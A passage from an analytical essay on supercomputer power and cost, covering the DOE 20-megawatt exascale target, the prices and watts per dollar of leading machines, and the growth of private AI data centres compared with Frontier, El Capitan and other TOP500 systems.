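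The Energy Department began paying chipmakers to work on the problem in 2012. In 2014 Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia wrote that reaching an exaflop/s by 2020 would take a more than twentyfold gain in efficiency, and would require improvements in architecture, circuits and manufacturing. The largest awards came in 2017, when AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia shared $258 million over three years, according to TechYes' *US government awards millions to HPE, Intel, and others*. The companies agreed to pay at least 40 percent of the total cost, which would bring the programme to at least $430 million. The recipients included all the companies that later built Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. AMD used some of its research from these years in Frontier's chips, but some of the work was never used.

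Frontier's design differed from the one in the study. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) reviews the predictions that Kogge, Dally and their colleagues made. The group correctly predicted that clock speeds would stay flat, that memory would move into stacks beside the processor, and that moving data would use most of the energy. They did not foresee that machines would combine ordinary processors with accelerators, or that builders would be able to cool 500-watt chips. Frontier also has fewer, larger nodes than the group's design, which had a great many small ones whose separate network connections used a lot of power.

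### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

The table compares the exascale machines with the target. Frontier appears twice because Oak Ridge later measured it again at a higher speed. The figures for November 2025 are from TOP500.

| Machine | List | LINPACK score (exaflop/s) | Machine power (MW) | MW per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.10 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| Frontier | November 2025 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
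| Aurora | November 2025 | 1.01 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| El Capitan | November 2025 | 1.81 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER | November 2025 | 1.00 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.20 | 42.2 | 19.2 |

The 20-megawatt target can mean 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, which is a target for efficiency, or 20 megawatts per machine, which is a limit on size. Frontier met the efficiency target with 52 gigaflops per watt, and Atchley and colleagues count this as a success. It narrowly exceeded the limit per machine, but only because it was slightly larger than it had to be to reach one exaflop/s. At the same efficiency, a 20-megawatt Frontier would have scored 1.04 exaflop/s.

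El Capitan is more efficient than Frontier but draws well over the 20-megawatt limit for a single machine. Aurora, which Intel built for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, misses both versions of the target. Its efficiency is low partly because it reaches only 51 percent of its theoretical peak on LINPACK. Even at Frontier's 66 percent and the same power, it would need about 30 megawatts per exaflop/s. Germany's JUPITER is the only exascale machine on the list that meets both versions, and it did so ten years after DARPA's original date.

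The American machines arrived later than every plan had projected. DARPA aimed for 2015, and the laboratories aimed for 2018 in their 2010 paper. When the Energy Department signed the final contracts around 2019, it expected Aurora and Frontier in 2021 and El Capitan by 2023. The Exascale Computing Project, the department's programme for exascale software and hardware, dates Frontier to 2022, Aurora to 2024 and El Capitan to 2025, although El Capitan was already first on the TOP500 in November 2024.

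These machines also met a narrower goal than the one DARPA had set. The 2008 group wanted a thousandfold gain in memory and data movement as well as arithmetic, including 100 petabytes of memory. Frontier has roughly 10, about the minimum the group thought necessary to run LINPACK. Kogge and Dally call Frontier's gains over Roadrunner in memory and bandwidth "miserable", and find that memory per unit of speed has fallen more than tenfold since 2008. A machine with 100 petabytes would have drawn considerably more power.

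### Did the limit delay exascale?

The hardware for an exaflop/s existed four years before Frontier. Kogge and Dally point out that a machine 6.7 times as large as Summit, the leader of 2018, would have sustained about an exaflop/s on about 67 megawatts. Nobody built such a machine, and if the Energy Department ruled it out because of the power, the 20-megawatt limit delayed exascale by four years, until chips reached 50 gigaflops per watt. Frontier fits this account well, since it debuted at 52 gigaflops per watt. Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine, also fits. It reportedly passed an exaflop/s on LINPACK in 2021 while drawing about 35 megawatts, so a buyer willing to accept more power seems to have reached exascale a year before Frontier.

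Cost explains the wait at least as well as power does. Summit cost roughly $200 million, so the 67-megawatt machine, 6.7 times as large, would have cost around $1.3 billion. According to Atchley and colleagues, the department budgeted $400 million to $600 million for each machine of Frontier's generation, so it could not have bought the 67-megawatt machine even if the electricity had been free.

The efficiency record also shows no clear effect of the limit. From Roadrunner to Frontier, efficiency grew 1.41-fold a year, slightly less than the 1.44-fold in the study's trend line. The research may still have mattered, because efficiency might otherwise have grown more slowly after Dennard scaling ended. But sales to gamers and AI companies also paid for better GPUs, and nobody can say how much of the gain depended on government money.

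The department's later decisions suggest that 20 megawatts was never a hard limit on a single machine. Physics Today's *DOE steps further toward exascale computing* (2018) reported that the department had opened bidding for its second and third exascale machines, with contracts worth up to $1.8 billion. The department reportedly allowed up to 40 megawatts but preferred 20 to 30. El Capitan, at 29.7 megawatts, is just inside the preferred range. Aurora had a separate contract, and the department accepted it at nearly double the 20-megawatt target.

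Atchley and colleagues, who helped build Frontier, likewise write that it "clearly excels" on power and that cost forced compromises. Memory accounted for more than a quarter of Frontier's price and storage for another 15 percent, so the department could not afford a thousandfold increase in everything. It asked instead for real applications to run 50 times as fast as on its machines of about 20 petaflop/s.

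The 20-megawatt figure looks mainly like a planning figure. It gave engineers a target and may well have discouraged anyone from proposing a 67-megawatt machine. But once the department was ready to buy, money was a tighter constraint than power, and the department allowed more power when a machine needed it.

Although the target was relaxed, power did not rise in proportion to budgets, because efficiency had improved much faster than price. Under the rule that electricity should not cost more than the machine, a budget of $400 million to $600 million would have justified 80 to 120 megawatts. No exascale machine on the list draws as much as 60 megawatts.

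### Power limits for the next machines

For the machines after Frontier, the department has given a range instead of a single number. DatacenterDynamics' *US plans exascale supercomputers 5-10x more powerful than Frontier* reports on a request for information about systems for 2025 to 2030, which the department expected to draw 20 to 60 megawatts. If "5-10x" refers to LINPACK speed, even the low end is difficult at that power. Five times Frontier's first score is 5.5 exaflop/s, which would take about 75 megawatts at the efficiency of KAIROS, the current record holder. The Next Platform read the request as a hint that the department would like 10 to 20 exaflop/s for Frontier's power and about $500 million, and doubted that this was possible. Such a machine would need at least 470 gigaflops per watt, more than six times the record.

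Some sites still have a fixed power limit. According to The Next Platform, NERSC's next machine has to fit within 20 megawatts, whatever its speed. This limit applies to one machine at one laboratory, and the buyer can meet it by ordering a smaller computer.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* describes an arrangement for two new machines at Oak Ridge. The laboratory hosts them and presumably supplies the electricity, while AMD and its partners pay for the hardware and share the computing time. In a deal like this, the laboratory provides a site with enough power but no longer buys the machine, so the old comparison between the price of a machine and the price of its power has little meaning for the laboratory.

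JUPITER, Europe's only exascale machine, has stayed well below 20 megawatts. Its operators stopped at exactly one exaflop/s, though at the same efficiency they could have built a machine about a quarter faster within 20 megawatts. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) says a second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, will follow in 2027.

A further thousandfold increase in performance would make any such limit impossible to keep. Kogge and Dally estimate that in a machine of a thousand exaflop/s in 2036, the 64-bit arithmetic circuits alone would draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, even if they used only a quarter as much energy per operation as today. They think specialised chips, shorter number formats and AI models that replace part of the calculation could still bring large gains on real scientific problems with the same power, and they don't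 propose raising the limit a hundredfold.

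## Procurement budgets and watts per dollar

Purchase prices are the most direct evidence for premise 3, that buyers kept their budgets up and spent efficiency gains on speed. Oak Ridge paid about $97 million for Titan, its leading machine of 2012, and later more than $600 million for Frontier, which drew 21 megawatts. At Frontier's price and power per unit of speed, the laboratory could have matched Titan for about $10 million and a third of a megawatt. Instead, it put the whole gain into speed and increased its budget as well.

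### What the leading machines cost

The prices in the table come mostly from contract announcements and press reports. The constant-dollar column adjusts them for US consumer price inflation from the year each machine began operating or took the lead.

| Machine | Year | Price at the time | Price in 2025 dollars | What the price covers | Machine power | Kilowatts per million 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
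| Cray-1 | 1977 | $8.9 million | $47 million | machine and disks | 0.115 MW | 2.4 |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | $12–20 million | $36–60 million | machine | 0.2 MW | 3–6 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | $55 million | $110 million | machine | 0.85 MW | 8 |
| ASCI White | 2000 | $110 million | $206 million | machine | 3.0 MW | 15 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | $350–400 million | $630–720 million | machine and development, perhaps the building | 3.2 MW | 4–5 |
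| Roadrunner | 2008 | $100–133 million | $150–200 million | machine (reports differ) | 2.35 MW | 12–16 |
| Titan | 2012 | $97 million | $136 million | upgrade of Jaguar | 8.2 MW | 60 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | $390 million | $540 million | unclear, probably some development | 17.8 MW | 33 |
| Summit | 2018 | $200 million | $256 million | share of a contract for two machines | 10.1 MW | 39 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | machine and development | 29.9 MW | 20 |
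| Frontier | 2022 | $600 million | $660 million | machine and some development | 21.1 MW | 32 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | $600 million | $620 million | whole contract | 29.7 MW | 48 |

The Cray-1's price is what the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado paid, including about $1 million for disks. Longbottom's figure of $7 million probably excludes the disks.

Some leading machines have no usable price because the reported figures also cover other things. IBM sold BlueGene/L together with another machine, ASC Purple, for $290 million. China reportedly spent 1.8 billion yuan, about $270 million, on TaihuLight, but that sum included the building and the development of a new processor. Summit's $325 million contract also covered Livermore's Sierra, and Summit is in the table only because press reports split the total.

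The two Japanese machines look expensive largely because the government paid to develop a processor that had few other buyers. Titan looks cheap because Oak Ridge kept Jaguar's cabinets, power supply and cooling.

### How fixed the budgets were

In constant dollars, the most expensive machine in the table cost about thirty times as much as the Cray-1. Among American machines, the price rose 13-fold from the Cray-1 to El Capitan, or 5.6 percent a year, while the American economy grew roughly three and a half times. Prices were therefore not "roughly fixed" over the whole period.

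It fits parts of the period better. From ASCI White in 2000 to Summit in 2018, the American machines in the table all cost between $136 million and $256 million. The large increases came with new national programmes. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its simulation programme bought ASCI Red for twice the price of a Cray-1, and then ASCI White for four times the price of a Cray-1. The exascale programme raised the price again, to more than two and a half times Summit's. SAGE had earlier brought a much larger increase of the same kind.

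European buyers are now paying similar sums. The contract for the Lumi-AI supercomputer is worth €387 million, between the prices of Summit and Frontier (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

When budgets are level and hardware improves more slowly than usual, supercomputer speed must also grow more slowly, as it has in recent years. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, published in November 2025, estimates that the largest machine would have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s by then if the list's old growth trend had continued. The largest machine, El Capitan, had a peak of 2.8 exaflop/s. At El Capitan's price and power use per exaflop/s, a machine on the trend line would have cost $1.7 billion and drawn 84 megawatts. The Energy Department accepted slower growth in speed rather than spend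 that much.

The table may exaggerate how reliably buyers spend their gains, because it includes only leading machines. A laboratory that used its gains to spend less would lose first place and drop out of the table. Following one buyer over time avoids this problem. Los Alamos has not had a top-ranked machine since Roadrunner. It paid $174 million for Trinity, which started work in 2015, and $105 million for its replacement, Crossroads, which followed in 2023. In constant dollars, Crossroads cost less than half as much as Trinity but was about one and a half times as fast. So Los Alamos used part of the gain to spend less and the rest to buy a faster machine.

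### Splitting the growth in power

The identity power = budget × watts per dollar splits the growth in power between the two factors. From the Cray-1 to Frontier, power rose from 115 kilowatts to 21.1 megawatts, or 183-fold. The budget rose from $47 million to $660 million in 2025 dollars, or 14-fold, which leaves a factor of 13 for watts per dollar:

183 (power) = 14 (budget) × 13 (watts per dollar)

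The two factors therefore contributed about equally, though neither is precise. They would be 18 and 10 with Longbottom's price for the Cray-1, and 12 and 16 if Frontier's price excluded roughly $100 million for development.

Adjusting for inflation makes a much larger difference. In nominal dollars, Frontier cost 68 times as much as the Cray-1, and watts per dollar rose only 2.7-fold, so nearly all the growth in power would seem to come from the budget. Constant dollars are the better measure here because most of the apparent increase in the budget was inflation.

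The split also varied a good deal over time:

| Period | Power | Budget (constant dollars) | Watts per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 to ASCI White | 26 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| ASCI White to Summit | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Summit to Frontier | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Between ASCI White and Summit, budgets were almost level, but power more than tripled because each dollar bought more watts. From Summit to Frontier, the larger budget accounts for all of the increase in power. The apparent fall in watts per dollar over that period may not be real, since Frontier's price includes development and Summit's share of its joint contract is uncertain.

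Frontier and El Capitan come close to a test with a fixed budget. The Energy Department ordered both from the same company, Cray, now part of HPE, for about $600 million each. El Capitan was 1.64 times as fast as Frontier was at its debut, but only 1.17 times as efficient. In the power formula, g is 1, a is 1.64 and e is 1.17, so power should rise by a factor of 1.64 / 1.17, or about 1.4. Actual power rose by about that much, from 21.1 to 29.7 megawatts.

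### Why a dollar buys more watts

Watts per dollar rise whenever speed per dollar improves faster than speed per watt. Between the Cray-1 and Frontier, speed per constant dollar grew about 56 percent a year and speed per watt about 47 percent. Over 45 years, that difference compounded to a 13-fold rise in watts per constant dollar.

Watts per constant dollar roughly tripled from the Cray-1 to ASCI Red, partly because mass production spread design costs over millions of other customers. Those costs add to a machine's price but not to its power draw. Fugaku, with its custom processor, drew only about half as many watts per dollar as Summit.

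But watts per dollar rose another sixfold from ASCI Red to El Capitan, and both machines used types of processor that their makers also sold to other customers. Dividing each machine's price and power by its number of main chips helps explain this increase.

| Machine | Main chips | Price per chip (2025 dollars) | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 9,216 | $12,000 | 92 W |
| El Capitan | about 45,000 | $14,000 | 660 W |

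Counting each chip's share of memory, network and everything else, the price per chip hardly changed in 27 years, but the power per chip rose sevenfold, largely because Dennard scaling ended. The later increase in watts per dollar therefore comes mostly from chips drawing more power, not from mass production.

The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for the power and cost of AI machines imply that watts per dollar rose about 5 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, close to the 6 percent a year between the Cray-1 and Frontier. The AI figure is weak evidence by itself, because the confidence interval for the growth in power includes rates at which watts per dollar would not have risen.

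A new kind of hardware might not continue the trend. If its makers sold it in small numbers at first, its price would have to cover a lot of design work and manufacturing losses, and each dollar would buy fewer watts. Watts per dollar also fell when transistors replaced tubes.

### How an agency arrives at a sum

An American laboratory can't order a machine as soon as a better chip appears. The Energy Department first approves a statement of why the machine is needed and a rough cost range. It later sets a budget and schedule, and Congress appropriates the money year by year. Frontier took about four years from the call for bids in 2018 to its first LINPACK score, and early planning had started well before the call.

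In its call for bids, a laboratory tells companies roughly how much money is available, how much faster its own programs have to run, and how much power the site can supply. Because the budget is largely settled in advance, companies compete on what they can deliver for it. If chips are cheaper or faster than expected, the laboratory usually gets a larger or faster machine.

A laboratory has little reason to return money budgeted for a computer. It generally can't move that money into salaries or another project without permission, and returning it could weaken the laboratory's next request. Its scientists also ask for far more computing time than it can give them. These incentives would produce the behaviour in premise 3 even if nobody at the agency thought the last few petaflop/s were worth their price.

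Laboratories replace a leading machine after about four to six years. By then the old machine needs more repairs, its maker no longer wants to supply parts, and a new one does far more work for the same electricity. Oak Ridge's leading machines came in 2012, 2018 and 2022, and the next is due in 2028. Oak Ridge switched Summit off in 2024, when it was still among the ten fastest machines in the world.

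Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than the size of these machines might suggest. If w is the machine's watts per dollar, c the cost of a watt for a year and T the service life in years, then

lifetime electricity / purchase price = w × c × T

Under the Energy Department's rule of about $1 million per megawatt-year, c is $1. Frontier draws 0.035 watts per dollar of its original price, so over five years each dollar of hardware needs about 18 cents of electricity. That makes electricity 15 percent of the combined cost of hardware and power. The share is about 20 percent for El Capitan and about 30 percent for Titan. It would have been a little over 1 percent for the Cray-1 if electricity had cost the same in constant dollars. These shares leave out staff and buildings and assume that a machine always draws as much power as it does on LINPACK.

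A buyer therefore gains only a little from choosing efficient hardware. Halving Frontier's power would have saved about $50 million over five years, enough to buy a machine 9 percent larger. Electricity would cost as much as the hardware only at 0.2 watts per dollar, the level implied by the old reasoning behind the 20-megawatt target. No machine in the table has reached half that level.

### Machines that companies help pay for

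The Energy Department has begun to change who pays for its newest machines. They are meant for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission, and a first round of 278 projects. Companies also contribute, though not always hardware. Microsoft offered $60 million, including $40 million in credit for its cloud computers and AI services over three years.

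The U.S. Department of Energy announced two machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, in October 2025. According to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), only Lux uses the new model, in which the department and private partners both invest. The department is buying Discovery through an ordinary competitive procurement. Tom's Hardware instead described both machines as part of one deal in which companies pay for the hardware. The announcement gives a total of more than $1 billion in public and private money for the two, but not each machine's price or how much each side is paying.

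Lux is small compared with Frontier. It has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators, which at 1,400 watts each would draw about 5.6 megawatts. The laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, says Lux reached 221 petaflop/s on LINPACK and entered the TOP500 in November 2026 at No. 14. The department had promised the machine for early 2026, but it was still under construction that July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Even with the delay, Lux entered the list just over a year after it was announced.

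Half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paying users, though AMD will use some of it for development and testing. Each customer has to commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, equivalent to running 40 of the machine's roughly 500 nodes continuously. At that minimum, the paid half has room for five customers at a time.

Discovery follows the older pattern. HPE will build it with AMD processors and accelerators, and the department expects it to be far faster than Frontier. Delivery is due in 2028, and Tom's Hardware expects it to begin operating in 2029.

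The largest planned machine is Solstice, at Argonne. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for a smaller companion, Equinox. Oracle, a cloud company, also agreed to give the department immediate access to AI computers while the new machines were being built. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice at 200 megawatts, which probably includes cooling and other loads but is still several times what any government machine on the TOP500 draws.

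Solstice would be hard to fund from a normal supercomputer budget. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, xAI's AI cluster, cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. At that rate Solstice would cost $3.5 billion, more than five times as much as Frontier, and its Blackwell chips are more expensive than the older ones in Colossus. The department hasn't published how it will divide the cost with Nvidia and Oracle.

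Both Argonne machines seem to be behind schedule. The department said in 2025 that construction for Equinox would begin immediately and that it expected delivery in 2026. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages", and neither was among the ten fastest machines on the November list.

A company that helps pay for a machine chooses the machine's size for different reasons than an agency does. An agency spends what Congress gives it, and its budget may stay level for years. A company can invest several times as much if it expects enough paying users, but it can also withdraw if demand falls or if it could earn more by using its chips elsewhere. Tom's Hardware named Oracle among the partners for the Oak Ridge machines, but Oracle no longer appears in OLCF's description of Lux.

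## Private AI clusters overtake the government machines

Companies already owned the largest computers by the time the Energy Department began sharing the cost of machines with industry. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Oak Ridge's Summit, which needed 13 megawatts including cooling. In March 2025 it was Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, which needed about 300 megawatts and cost about $7 billion. Premise 4 is that AI developers would respond to new hardware as government buyers did. Nobody can observe that yet, but the growth of AI clusters on today's hardware shows how much the two kinds of buyer already differ.

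### Growth from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They included a machine if its AI chips were on one campus and it was at least 1 percent as fast as the leading machine of its time. The growth rates come from the 57 machines that ranked in the top ten when they started.

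The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. They include about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more than companies, so the data on government machines are probably more complete. Very large clusters are hard to keep out of the news, so the data are less likely to miss machines at the top of the ranking, but one missing machine could still change an estimated growth rate or date.

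The table compares these rates with the growth from Summit to El Capitan, calculated from their TOP500 entries and their prices in constant dollars.

| Growth per year | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Summit to El Capitan, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.5-fold (16-bit) | 1.5-fold (64-bit) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34-fold | 1.27-fold |
| Cost | 1.9-fold | 1.16-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.20-fold |

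Efficiency improved at nearly the same rate in both columns, but spending grew at different rates, and that gap is about as large as the gap in power growth. The right-hand column is based on only two machines, but the top machine's power has grown even more slowly over the longer record, at 12 percent a year since 1976. The left-hand column includes government machines such as Summit and Frontier, so it understates the growth of company machines. The speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities.

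### When companies took the lead

Companies took the lead in speed about six months before they took the lead in power. Frontier had been the fastest since 2022, with a peak of 14.4 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. On 12 March 2024 Meta announced two clusters, each with 24,576 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak of 24.3 exaflop/s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Frontier and a single Meta cluster each used about 40 megawatts, so the Meta cluster was 1.7 times as fast for roughly the same power. Counting an Amazon system with 20,000 H100s would move the change in the speed lead back to July 2023, but Epoch AI, which published the underlying data, thinks that system was probably several separate clusters.

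The private clusters' lead in power is harder to date. In late August 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave offered clusters of up to 42,000 chips, which would have needed about 60 megawatts. But Epoch AI considers it only likely that a cluster that large existed, and Argonne's Aurora, which drew 38.7 megawatts on LINPACK, probably had a facility-wide peak similar to that cluster's. Private clusters were clearly ahead by early September, when Colossus started with 100,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure from Epoch AI's data for a comparable Tesla cluster, Colossus needed about 140 megawatts.

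El Capitan did not regain the lead for the government machines. When it took first place on the TOP500 in November 2024, its 16-bit peak was 44 percent of Colossus's. That figure fell to 22 percent after xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips.

Short number formats account for only part of Colossus's lead. An H100 has a 64-bit peak of 67 teraflop/s, so 200,000 of them have a combined peak of 13.4 exaflop/s, nearly five times LineShine's. If Colossus could sustain 65 percent of that on LINPACK, it would score about 8.7 exaflop/s, compared with 19.6 exaflop/s for all 500 machines on the November 2026 list combined. Newer clusters might score lower because some of the latest AI chips have almost no 64-bit hardware. Nvidia's B300, for example, has about a fiftieth of the H100's 64-bit speed.

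### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI now estimates the IT power of whole sites, which is the capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding power for cooling. The first column of figures comes from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, and the other two come from its database later that month.

| Site | Owner | IT power, 6 November | IT power, late November | Computing capacity, late November |
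|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million H100s |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million H100s |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1.02 million H100s |

Colossus 2's estimated power rose by 300 megawatts within weeks, which put it in first place. The increase could come from new equipment, a better estimate or both, and it is no larger than the method's usual error.

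The last column gives the number of H100s that would match each site's 8-bit speed. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon-designed chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s on this measure, or 3 percent of Colossus 2.

The 300 megawatts for the original Colossus include cooling, so they can't be compared directly with IT power. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power, by default, by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. That gives about 1,240 megawatts for New Carlisle and 1,740 for Colossus 2, which is almost six times the figure for the original Colossus 20 months earlier.

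According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In the same data, the computing record moved from one site to another seven times between August 2024 and May 2026. By comparison, first place on the TOP500 has changed fourteen times in 24 years.

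### How satellite images yield megawatts

Few owners publish their power use, but nearly all the electricity in a data centre turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify the type of cooling unit in an image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these measurements into a capacity for each unit. Then

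IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the same units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

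Some estimates are less close. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Across all its methods, Epoch AI expects four out of five IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That puts Colossus 2 between about 890 and 1,740 megawatts. New Carlisle's range, about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, overlaps much of this, so it is uncertain which site has more IT power. Even the low end of Colossus 2's range is 21 times LineShine's 42.2 megawatts.

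The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them. If New Carlisle uses that design, its estimate has to come from other evidence.

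Analysts can often use permits, which list backup generators and their capacity, and companies sometimes announce how many chips they have installed. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's share of server power, then adding 14 percent for other equipment, gives a more reliable estimate than counting fans. For Abilene, six estimates from different kinds of evidence ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

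### Sites and machines

A TOP500 entry describes one machine working on one problem. Epoch AI, by contrast, counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, even if no network joins them. Some sites also have several users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. A site may therefore contain several AI clusters, and its total power is an upper limit on the power of any one of them.

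A single cluster rarely works on only one training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The rest of a cluster can run experiments, train other models or answer users' questions. Government machines also divide their time among many jobs, but their owners have to run LINPACK across most of the machine to get a good score. Comparing single clusters can also understate the computing power used to train a model, because developers reportedly trained some models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on several clusters at once.

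IT power is also a capacity, and Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of it. At that rate, Colossus 2's hardware would average 750 to 1,000 megawatts, or 18 to 24 times as much as LineShine draws when running LINPACK.

Differences in numerical precision distort comparisons of speed even more. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, 561 and 442 petaflop/s, but Eagle's 8-bit peak is nearly seven times Fugaku's.

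Each of these corrections is far too small to remove a twentyfold difference in power. They matter more for claims about the size of a single training run, which cannot be determined from site estimates.

### Why companies stay off the list

Running LINPACK takes a machine away from paying work. The benchmark needs about ⅔n³ operations to solve n equations, which works out to a run of about four and a half hours for LineShine at the problem size Meuer and colleagues list. If Colossus's hardware lasts four years, its price is equivalent to $200,000 an hour, so a run of that length would cost nearly $1 million. Engineers usually need many trial runs first. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls the benchmark a distraction for the owners of private clusters. Pilz and colleagues add that companies prefer to keep competitors guessing about their largest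 machines. The Next Platform notes that some owners run the test while checking a new machine but never submit the result.

Companies owned three of the ten fastest machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list: Microsoft's Eagle and two machines of the Italian energy company Eni. But Eagle has the 8-bit speed of only about 15,000 H100s. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which is not on the list, has about fifty times that speed.

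### The fewest new machines since 1993

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, down from 45 a year earlier. Weng reports that the combined score of all 500 rose by 4.4 percent in six months. That increase, about 0.8 exaflop/s, is less than the score of Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 accelerators. By contrast, companies and governments have installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and the amount they add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

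The list's organisers link the shortage of new entries to AI. They told the magazine Network World that growth had moved to "AI factories" and from capability systems, which are built for single very hard problems, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also attributes the shortage to AI data centres absorbing new hardware.

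This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the two happened together. AI companies may be outbidding laboratories for chips. Or companies that once submitted machines may now be buying AI clusters and keeping them private, in which case laboratories could be buying as much as before. Slow progress in 64-bit efficiency may also contribute, by giving owners less reason to replace a working machine. AI demand probably explains part of the fall, but showing that it caused a shortage for laboratories would require data on their chip prices and delivery times.

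### Money and purpose

Companies' machines draw more power than government ones because companies spend more. xAI's Colossus needed 8.6 times as much power as the 35 megawatts reported for the government's El Capitan, and cost 11 times as much. These ratios compare estimates for Colossus with reported figures for El Capitan. Applying Epoch AI's formulas to El Capitan as well gives 69 megawatts and $1.8 billion, three times what the government paid. On that basis, Colossus needed about four times as much power and cost about four times as much. Either way, the two machines have similar watts per dollar, and xAI's larger budget accounts for nearly all of the difference in power.

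Epoch AI's cost model supports the same conclusion. It assumes $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for land and buildings per gigawatt of IT power, and uses the same figures for every year because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. This makes a / e in the power formula close to one, so power grows at about the same rate as the budget. By these figures, the hardware in Colossus 2 cost about $32 billion, more than fifty times the price of El Capitan.

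No science agency has a budget like that. Companies do because they expect the machines to earn money. Pilz and colleagues describe how the purpose of the leading machines changed. In 2019 the largest, Summit and its sister machine Sierra, ran simulations and other research for government laboratories. Products such as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot then showed that companies could sell the output of large AI models. Investors paid for larger clusters, which produced better models, which attracted more users and investment. The companies' share of the AI computing in the data rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025.

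Companies can also spend money before they earn it. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. A government laboratory has to wait for Congress to approve funding. The Frontier supercomputer took about four years to order and build, while the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

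An AI company needs more chips whenever more people use its models, even if the models stay the same. Government laboratories hardly have this kind of demand, and a weapons laboratory wants a larger machine so that it can run finer simulations. The chips that serve customers do not all have to be in one place, because different users' questions can go to different buildings. Companies therefore build dozens of large clusters where a government builds a few, and part of the growth at their biggest sites comes from work that smaller sites could have done.

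## Hardware changes that were planned for supercomputers and failed

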